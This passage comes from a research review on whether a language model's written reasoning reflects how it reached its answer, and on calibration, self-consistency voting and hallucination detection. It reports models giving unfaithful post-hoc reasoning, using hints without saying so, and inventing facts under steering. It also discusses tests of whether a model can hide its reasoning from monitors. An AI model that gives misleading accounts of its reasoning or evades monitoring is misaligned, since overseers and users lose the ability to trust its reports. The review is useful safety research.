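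A probe shows that the answer is there, but not that the model uses it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, went further and changed it. They gave five small chat models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded the activations just before the reasoning began and averaged them separately for the questions that a model went on to answer yes and no. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

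*w* = (average activation before "yes") − (average activation before "no")

How far a new question's activation extends along *w* predicts the model's answer. Given one question the model will answer yes and one it will answer no, this measure correctly identified which was which at least 98% of the time on two of the four tasks, but only 69% to 88% of the time on logical deduction, where the models most needed their reasoning.

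Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model reasoned:

steered activation = activation + α*w*

A positive α pushes the model toward yes and a negative one toward no. These pushes often changed the answer, more often than equally large pushes in a random direction. For example, the model had correctly called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. When the researchers steered the model toward yes, it called the sentence plausible and wrote in support that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player".

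Invented facts like this were one of two common results of steering. In the other, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A careful reader could catch the faulty conclusion without knowing anything about sport, but would have to know the subject to catch an invented fact. Most people know enough about Messi to do that, but few know enough about a minor chemist.

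Written reasoning can change a model's early answer, even when the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it. Cox and colleagues could predict models' answers about anachronisms almost perfectly in advance, but when they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, the models changed more than half of their answers. The researchers also tried steering one reasoning model and rarely changed its answers, so the result may not carry over to the models people now use.

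Reasoning can also fail to correct an initial bad judgement. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models, three of them from Anthropic, evaluate sources. The models trusted sources with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones, and turning reasoning on made no real difference.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The studies that found reasoning helps models recall rare facts used very different questions from those that found the answer is already there when models start to write. DeepSeek-R1 gets about 90% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions right, but less than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on hard closed-book questions. It must have changed some of the answers, so the model can't have settled all of them in advance. None of the studies that looked inside a model used questions like those.

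Difficulty matters partly because a transformer can take only a limited number of sequential steps without writing anything down. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out, a long enough calculation therefore has to go through the chain of thought at some point. A hard science problem may need many such steps, unlike an easy exam question.

A rare fact is hard for a model to recall, but recalling it may not involve a long calculation that the model has to write out. Gekhman and colleagues found that meaningless filler produced much of the gain in recall they measured. The act of writing may therefore produce the answer, while the text itself neither justifies an earlier answer nor shows how the model reached the new one.

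*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning came mostly from questions on which the model already had a strong belief. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely when its belief was weak. Readers would most like an accurate account of how the model reached its answer when a factual question is hard, but the written reasoning may be least likely to provide one there.

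### Bad reasons for true answers

Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints about logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that uses a helpful hint without acknowledging it gives a right answer with a misleading explanation.

Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar in hard maths problems. One problem was to find the whole numbers *n* for which a certain equation has solutions, and the only answer is *n* = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger *n*, although it had shown no such examination, and gave the correct answer.

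Unfaithfulness therefore doesn't make an answer false. It makes the reasons weaker evidence that the answer is true. How strong they are depends on how much more often the model writes reasoning that good for true answers than for false ones:

odds of truth after reading = odds of truth before × P(such reasoning if true) / P(such reasoning if false)

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, or odds of 4 to 1. If it writes equally good reasoning for its false answers, the chance that an answer is right is still 80% after the reader sees the reasoning. If it writes reasoning that good twice as often when its answer is true, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89%. When a model picks an answer on other grounds and then finds support for it, the reasoning is weaker evidence that the answer is true, except where false answers are hard to support, as with a proof that the reader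 can check.

Arcuschin and colleagues therefore think that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting bad answers than for confirming good ones. The evaluation group METR is more optimistic. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that models use when a task demands memory or planning, rather than as a story about their reasoning. It argues that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it doesn't report every step. This argument is persuasive for monitoring a model during a long, difficult task, but it is less helpful to someone who has asked for a date, because the model may not need the scratchpad to answer.

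### When less of the reasoning is in words

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, and that part of its reasoning therefore isn't in natural language. Models with recurrent depth generally run the same layers several times before writing each token. OpenAI researchers disputed the reporting. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra can't take substantially more steps in sequence than GPT-4 can without writing anything.

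OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement doesn't mention the method, but acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and partly to its ability to solve problems "with fewer written steps". On complex tasks, Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs.

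Every transformer does some of its work without text, and the important question is how much. Raschka, in a technical discussion of the reports, notes that repeated layers would let a model write fewer intermediate steps and do more in activations that nobody can read as text, but that making a model larger has the same effect. Lanham and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when their larger models depended less on their written reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer earlier in larger models. If the trend continues, models will have the answers to more factual questions before they write anything, and the reasons they then give will be closer to post-hoc explanations.

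## Does reasoning make models more confident in wrong answers?

A wrong answer does less harm if the model expresses doubt about it. Reasoning should lead the model to express that doubt if it tests the answer, but not if it only gives arguments for the answer.

### Two kinds of confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking for it, for example as a number from 0 to 100 alongside the answer. This is called stated confidence, and the model generates the number in the same way as any other text. Researchers can also use the probabilities that the model computes for each token as it writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. Companies generally don't release token probabilities for their reasoning models, so studies of commercial models mostly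 rely on stated confidence.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 28 (70%) right. The differences are 15 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points. The model's average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 73%, a gap of 5 points, because underconfidence in the 60% answers partly cancels overconfidence in the 90% answers. Calibration error counts both differences as positive, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence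 and accuracy.

If a model answered 100 questions with 73% confidence each and got 73 right, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't show which 27 answers were wrong. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 50% means that confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones.

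The point at which a model is asked for its confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which is about whether the model can solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which is about whether this particular answer is right.

### Questions the model keeps getting wrong

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025, and asked the models how confident they were. They looked at the questions that the models got wrong at low, medium and high effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort.

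This selection leaves out every question on which more reasoning fixed a mistake. Across all questions, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. But SimpleQA, the only set that tests recall with open-ended questions, is the most relevant to someone asking for an obscure fact. On that set, accuracy rose only a little and calibration error rose much more.

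Mei and colleagues also had a fresh copy of each model look for flaws in the reasoning and give its own confidence in the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found a related problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it 300 statements from United Nations climate reports and asked how confident the reports' scientists were in each one, from low to very high. The model overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% on average with no reasoning, and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens. Reasoning therefore led the model to exaggerate the strength of the scientific evidence, but these figures don't measure its confidence in its own answers.

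### Why the answer's probability rises

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied token probabilities in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, a model answered "3 inches" when the right answer was 2. As its reasoning converged on 3, the probability of that answer rose above its level without reasoning. On a set of visual maths problems, the final answer's probability rose at almost the same rate whether the reasoning ended in a right answer or a wrong one.

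A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. A model's overall chance of giving an answer is an average over all the traces it might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

Suppose six traces in ten lead to "3 inches", the other four lead to "2 inches", and the model almost always gives the answer its trace leads to. Whichever answer it gives will then have a token probability near 100%, although the model gives "3 inches" only 60% of the time. After a trace, the token probability mostly measures how well the answer fits the trace.

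Welch and colleagues tested this explanation by masking every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculating the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. On about 3,900 questions combining images with general knowledge, the score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised the score to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On the maths problems, masking the answer helped much less, perhaps because the rest of the working still implies it.

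They also had one model reason and answer repeatedly in a conversation that kept all its earlier reasoning and answers. On 200 maths problems, the probability it assigned to its answer rose to almost 100% after a single round, but it didn't become more accurate.

These results don't explain why o3-mini stated higher confidence. Reasoning didn't systematically raise the vision-language models' confidence when it was measured as the probability they gave to "yes" when asked whether their answers were correct.

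### The commitment argument

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, give an argument that would cover stated confidence as well:

1. The model settles on a first guess in the opening words of its reasoning.
2. It writes everything else with that guess in view, so it is more likely to write text that supports the guess than text that contradicts it.
3. As the reasoning gets longer, it becomes more consistent with the guess, and the model states higher confidence when its reasoning is more consistent.
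4. Whether the answer is right depends only on the first guess, which never changes.

Longer reasoning would then raise confidence without raising accuracy.

The third step doesn't quite follow. The paper suggests measuring consistency by the share of tokens that support the guess. If 90% of tokens support it throughout, the share is the same after 1,000 tokens as after 100. Confidence would rise only if early support led to more support and raised the share, or if the model responded to the amount of supporting text instead of the share.

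The fourth step conflicts with the paper's own results. Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, with prompts ranging from "answer directly" to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.9%, but it would not have changed if first guesses never did. Reasoning must have corrected at least (73.9 − 46.1) / (100 − 46.1), or about 52%, of the wrong guesses, and more if it also spoiled some right ones. Average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy halved, from 49 points to 24.5. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise their first guesses.

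These figures are rough. Only 42% of responses contained a usable answer and confidence, so the prompts may have been compared on somewhat different questions. The paper also reports calibration errors of 1.5 to 10.4 points, smaller than the gaps between confidence and accuracy. That is impossible if both describe the same answers, so the calibration errors can't be relied on.

Other models revise their reasoning too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 small models. Models trained to reason corrected an earlier step or claim in about 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. Correcting a step may not change the answer, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models changed their answers after reasoning in about a quarter of cases or more. The assumption that models stick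 to their first guess works better for easy exam questions, where Boppana and colleagues could predict the final answer almost from the start.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that reasoning corrects many errors but leaves the model very confident in the rest. With the heaviest reasoning, Llama got 26% of the questions wrong, and its average confidence across all questions was about 98%. Even if it was 100% confident in every right answer, its average confidence in the wrong ones must have been about 94%.

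### When reasoning makes a model less overconfident

The best evidence on the other side comes from factual questions. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. This held even for closed-book questions, where the two kinds of model were about equally accurate.

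They also varied the reasoning of a single model, a distilled version of R1. On TriviaQA, the model's calibration error was 15.0 points without reasoning and 4.2 with it. They then had GPT-4.1 cut the reasoning down to the parts that directly supported the final answer, removing the alternatives and backtracking. With this one-sided version, the error rose to 16.1 points, slightly worse than with no reasoning. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 73% in all three conditions.

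One trace shows how considering an alternative can affect confidence. The model correctly answered Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer. Its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. Simply making the model reason for longer didn't reliably improve calibration. The model also rarely stated a confidence below 55%, with or without good reason.

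Nyandwi and colleagues found less benefit from expressions of doubt. Models trained to reason expressed doubt far more often than other models, but their certainty was no better matched to the strength of their reasoning. GPT-4o had the right answers when it judged this match, which may have influenced its labels.

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles with several valid answers, such as finding every timetable that satisfies a set of rules or every group of numbers that adds up to a target. They compared a model's stated confidence with the share of the valid answers it had found. With short chains of thought, calibration error on the timetables was above 78% for every model family. Long reasoning reduced it by at least 18%, and extra rounds of reflection lowered confidence and increased the number of solutions found. But Qwen3-8B with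 long reasoning still found only about 10% of the valid timetables, and its calibration error was 77%. It was the only model they tested with both short and long reasoning, so the other comparisons were between different models.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things:

| Study | Change in reasoning | What confidence is about | Effect on overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
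| Mei and colleagues | Low to high effort | Answers that stay wrong | Rises |
| Welch and colleagues | None to some | One answer, using token probabilities | Usually rises |
| Yoon and colleagues | None to some | One recalled fact | Falls |
| Guan and colleagues | Short to long | Whether a list is complete | Falls |

In the timetable puzzles, a model can find evidence that it was overconfident. If it finds another timetable and confirms that it follows the rules, its earlier list was incomplete. On a closed-book question, the model may generate another answer, but it has to judge that answer using the same memory that produced the first one.

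That may work well enough on TriviaQA, where the distilled R1 model already knew about 70% of the answers. SimpleQA asks about more obscure facts, so a model may fail to think of a good alternative to its guess, or may invent support for it. This would explain why more reasoning worsened calibration on SimpleQA, but none of these studies varied the obscurity of the facts while keeping everything else the same.

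The amount of reasoning may also matter. A model might raise the obvious alternatives in the first few hundred tokens, then mostly repeat the case for its chosen answer. Welch and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both found that longer traces went with lower confidence, but this doesn't show that lengthening a trace lowers confidence, because harder questions tend to produce both.

### Fewer errors, but harder to detect

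Developers can use a model's confidence to catch false answers before anyone sees them. A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer is to be false, using token probabilities, activations, the model's stated certainty or agreement across samples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors with and without chain-of-thought prompts. The prompts generally reduced hallucinations but made detection worse in 440 of 768 setups (57%).

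For example, a model answered that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer", when it is closest in early January. Without reasoning, a detector gave this answer a high hallucination score. With reasoning, the model gave the same wrong answer, but the score was only average. In another case, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. With a step-by-step prompt, it mentioned "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

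Reasoning can make the remaining errors harder to catch in two ways. It can raise the model's confidence in an error it fails to fix, as in the Matthau example. It may also fix the errors the model was already unsure about, which were the easiest to detect, and leave those where it confidently recalls the wrong fact. The remaining errors would then be harder to spot on average, even if reasoning never changed the model's confidence in any of them.

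Whether more errors get through depends on both effects:

undetected errors = all errors × share that the detector misses

On the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, chain-of-thought prompting cut Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 19.2% to 8.4%, while the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 80.0% to 76.1%. A detector would have to miss more than twice as large a share of errors as before for more of them to go undetected, which seems unlikely after such a small drop. On TriviaQA, the error rate fell only from 20.6% to 18.4%, so missing a 12% larger share would cancel the benefit. Weaker detection therefore matters most for plain factual questions, where reasoning removes fewer errors.

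The size of the detection problem is uncertain, partly because it depends on how researchers grade the answers. In Cheng and colleagues' breakdown of results for seven of the detectors, detection got worse in about 66% of setups when they graded answers by matching the reference answer's text, and in about 53% when they graded by meaning. Detectors that compare several sampled answers generally held up better than those that rely on the model's own certainty.

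## Does agreement among repeated answers show that they are right?

A model can be very confident in a wrong answer, so researchers also ask it the same question several times, in separate conversations, and check whether the answers match. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so each attempt can produce different reasoning and a different answer.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used this variation to improve accuracy. Its method, self-consistency, samples several chains of thought and selects the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

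Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because a hard problem can often be solved in several ways that all give the same right answer, while mistaken attempts tend to give different answers. With 40 sampled answers per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the GSM8K maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting also helped with some factual questions. When asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the US, PaLM asserted in its default answer that it is. In two other samples it correctly answered no, and in one of those it gave populations of about 88,000 for the city in Georgia and 95,000 for the one in New York. Those figures weren't quite right, but the vote counts only final answers. On closed-book yes/no questions, accuracy rose from 74.2% with one chain of thought to 78.4% with voting. On HotpotQA, which requires linking facts, it rose from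 28.9% to 33.8%.

Accuracy on GSM8K was also higher when more of the sampled answers agreed, so Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a warning that the model doesn't know the answer. Many systems now go further and treat high agreement as a reason to trust an answer.

### When a vote finds the truth

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its errors are split evenly among six wrong answers, each appears 10% of the time, so the right answer is four times as common as any other. The most common answer among five samples, with ties broken at random, is then right about 60% of the time. With enough samples, it is almost always right.

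Now suppose that all the errors fall on one wrong answer, which the model therefore gives 60% of the time. A vote over five samples is right only if at least three of them are:

P(vote is right) = 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 32%

If a model is right 40% of the time on a single try and its wrong answers are all the same, the accuracy of a majority vote falls to about 21% with 15 samples and 15% with 25. With the same single-try accuracy, voting helps when the errors are scattered across different answers.

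As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. The right answer wins if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even if it makes up less than half of the samples. When there are only two possible answers, it needs more than half, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for juries in 1785.

On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 chains of thought for each GPQA-Diamond question from two small models with no special reasoning training. Choosing the most common answer instead of taking one sample lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

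Voting can hurt on most questions and still raise the average because the gains can be larger than the losses. If the most common answer to one of these four-option questions is wrong, the right answer must have less than half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 percentage points. If the most common answer is right, it may have only slightly more than a quarter of the samples, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. For Qwen, the largest loss Bahuguna found was 47 points and the largest gain was 66. For Llama, they were 46 and 70.

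Llama's results say less than Qwen's, because its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% it would get by guessing.

### Agreement about recalled facts

Agreement was a better guide to accuracy in tests with closed-book questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, asked several models each question 100 times. The more often a model gave an answer, the more likely it was to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right, so an answer given 30 times in 100 was right about 30% of the time. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 87% to 90% on TriviaQA and Jeopardy questions, for three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

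Agreement is probably a sign of accuracy here because a model that doesn't know a fact tends to guess differently each time. If it doesn't know a stranger's birthday, it has 365 dates to choose from. But a model that has learned a misconception, such as that the Earth is closest to the Sun in the northern summer, may repeat it in every answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind. They compared a model's default answer with 15 randomly sampled answers, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested models from the Qwen and Llama families on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors.

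They then tested semantic entropy, a detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, its AUROC for separating right answers from errors was 88% when the errors were inconsistent, but 46%, slightly worse than chance, when they were self-consistent. On TriviaQA, the figures were 92% and 52%.

A detector that measures the spread among answers will almost by definition miss an error that every sample repeats, because the spread is zero and the error gets the best possible score. More worryingly, the other detectors Tan and colleagues tried, including probes that read the model's activations, also did worse on these errors.

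Agreement can still look good overall, because AUROC averages over both kinds of error:

overall AUROC = *s* × AUROC for self-consistent errors + (1 − *s*) × AUROC for inconsistent errors

Here *s* is the share of errors that are self-consistent. If *s* were 10%, Llama's TriviaQA figures would give an overall score of 0.1 × 52% + 0.9 × 92% = 88%, in line with the good results above. A detector can therefore score well overall while performing poorly on self-consistent errors.

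Voting can't correct an error when none of the sampled answers is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that the most common of 16 answers from a reasoning model was right on 78.6% of TriviaQA questions, while at least one of the 16 was right on 87.2%. None was right on the remaining 12.8%, which made up about three-fifths of the questions the vote got wrong. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence raised accuracy only to 79.1%.

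### A popular wrong answer

Agreement has been a worse guide to correctness on hard science and maths questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. For an assignment, they had sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question on GPQA-Diamond and AIME, a maths competition with whole-number answers. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive for every combination of model, prompt and test set, but it was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match.

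The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA-Diamond results. Its most common answer was right 52% of the time when agreement was this high, compared with 48% overall, so high agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right.

The data are limited because the participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding reran part of the comparison on 48 questions, using known model versions. GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82%) and were no more accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that agreement among GPT-4.1's answers was a less reliable sign that they were right.

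Some of the agreement may also have come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same in substance on only 35% of the 48 questions. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions this drop is uncertain. Closed-book questions have no options, so they don't have this problem.

Samples from separate conversations can't influence one another, so their agreement on a wrong answer needs some other explanation. The simplest is that the model has a stable preference for that answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much this explains. They grouped the samples for each question into runs. To predict the agreement in one run, they used the other runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer, then simulated votes in which every sample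 was an independent draw at those rates. Among votes that ended in a wrong answer, they calculated:

share explained = agreement in simulated votes / agreement in real votes

In Ding's data, the share for the GPT-4.1 models was 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, it was about 100% on both. The remainder for GPT-4.1 may reflect only the participants' different prompts, since a simulation that let the preferences vary from run to run more than accounted for it. Zhang and colleagues tested the open-weight models with one fixed procedure, so they can't tell whether the difference between the two groups comes from the models or from how people sampled them.

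On this account, a wrong answer needs no special cause to be repeated. If the model has a 90% chance of giving an answer, about 90% of the samples will contain it, whether it is true or false. This does not explain why the model prefers a false answer.

More accurate models make fewer errors that voting could correct. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on questions from the American law school admission test, which mostly require reasoning about a given text. Across 1,037 questions, voting over five samples corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answer wrong. When GPT-5 and the other leading models got a question wrong, they typically chose the same wrong option all five times.

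Rewording the question doesn't necessarily expose such errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, some from analyst exams, using several equivalent wordings of each. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models got about nine in ten questions right, but 60% of their errors were at least 80% consistent across wordings. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

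### What changes when the model reasons

A chain of thought could reduce agreement by sending each sample down a different line of reasoning, or increase it by leading them all to the same mistake. In Ding's data, prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut the error rate of its highly consistent answers on GPQA-Diamond from 39% to 28%. Much of that drop came from better accuracy overall, and the evidence that agreement became a better guide to correctness was borderline.

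*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides the cleanest test, switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. These answers make up half of the study's 74,944, and the rest come from four other models. Three of the test sets contained maths problems with open answers, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro were multiple choice.

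The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, are identical. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question and *n*ₐ of them are the particular answer *a*, then:

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The sum has one term for each different wrong answer. For example, if six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those are 12 and two are 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47%. It would be 100% if all six matched and zero if no two matched.

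The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13.3 percentage points. The table also shows the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right. Each cell gives the figure with reasoning off, then on.

| Test set | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% → 51% | 30% → 49% | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
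| AIME | 14% → 26% | 10% → 19% | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 22% → 25% | 16% → 59% | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65% → 77% | 61% → 74% | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% → 75% | 59% → 77% | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

The index covers only questions with at least two wrong answers, and a reasoning model has fewer of these. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that met this condition in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 12.4 points. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, and the two models answered the same questions, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any one result.

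Reasoning may mainly remove careless slips, which produce a different number each time, and leave mistakes that have a stable cause. The remaining wrong answers could then agree more often without the model having gained any new false beliefs.

Reasoning also made the models right more often, which leaves fewer questions where scattered errors could save the vote. If most of the samples are right, the vote is right however the errors fall. The share of questions where fewer than half were right, which Althoubi calls the danger zone, shrank from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. (It includes questions where all eight answers were wrong, which no vote can rescue.)

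These effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, both in the study's four reasoning models and in the four without reasoning. Agreement was a slightly worse sign of correctness with reasoning on. Across the other four test sets, its AUROC was 80.5% with reasoning and 86.9% without for the 8B model, and 83.0% with and 89.3% without for the 32B model. But this difference did not hold on every test set, or when Althoubi compared models from different families.

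None of these questions tested closed-book recall with open answers, so it is unclear whether reasoning concentrates errors there too. If it does, the offsetting benefit is likely to be smaller. Reasoning shrank the danger zone by a factor of at least 3.4 on the maths sets but only about 1.4 to 1.6 on the multiple-choice ones. When Gekhman and colleagues turned on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of SimpleQA-Verified questions without a right answer fell by a factor of only 1.1. With so many failures left, it would matter a great deal whether the model repeated the same wrong answer to a question or gave different ones.

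### Asking a different model

A second model may not make the same errors as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe that read a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA from 79% to 85%.

But models from different companies often learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In a small test by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong. Their general preferences for certain answer letters would account for about five of those matches.

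Multiple-choice questions exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because a four-option question has only three wrong answers. When the answer is a name or a date, two models that are guessing will rarely give the same one. Agreement on an obscure name is therefore better evidence that the answer is right than agreement on a multiple-choice option, unless both models learned the same false claim. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that combining models helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

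### Reading an agreement score

Disagreement among repeated answers is a more reliable sign of error than agreement is of accuracy. If a model names five different people in five attempts at a question with one correct answer, at least four of the answers are wrong. When answers disagree, developers can have the model abstain, search for a source, or show the user the conflicting answers.

High agreement shows that the model has a stable answer, and how much that is worth depends on how often the model is right about such questions. Suppose that all five samples agree for 80% of the questions a model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. On easy questions, where the model is right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer has a 94% chance of being true:

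(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

On hard questions, where the model is right 30% of the time, a unanimous answer has only a 63% chance of being right. A user who sees "5 out of 5" can't tell whether the question is a hard one. The true figure for hard questions may be even lower, because models may also repeat their errors more often on them.

The attempts also need to be separate. When asked "are you sure?" in the same conversation, the model can read its earlier answer and may only become more confident, as in the repeated rounds that Welch and colleagues tested. Asking the question in reverse is a harder test than repeating it. Repeating either question about the Ajay River and Salar de Arizaro would not have revealed that Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself. A model that has firmly learned something false may pass this test too, and then only an outside source will reveal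 the error.

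## Do people shown the reasoning accept more wrong answers?

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer and has to judge it from the text alone. Seeing the model's reasoning might help them reject a wrong answer, or it might make every answer easier to believe.

### Explanations from older AI systems

Before chatbots were common, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people judge an AI system's answers. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some people worked alone. Others had help from an AI system that was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, which was about as accurate as a person working alone.

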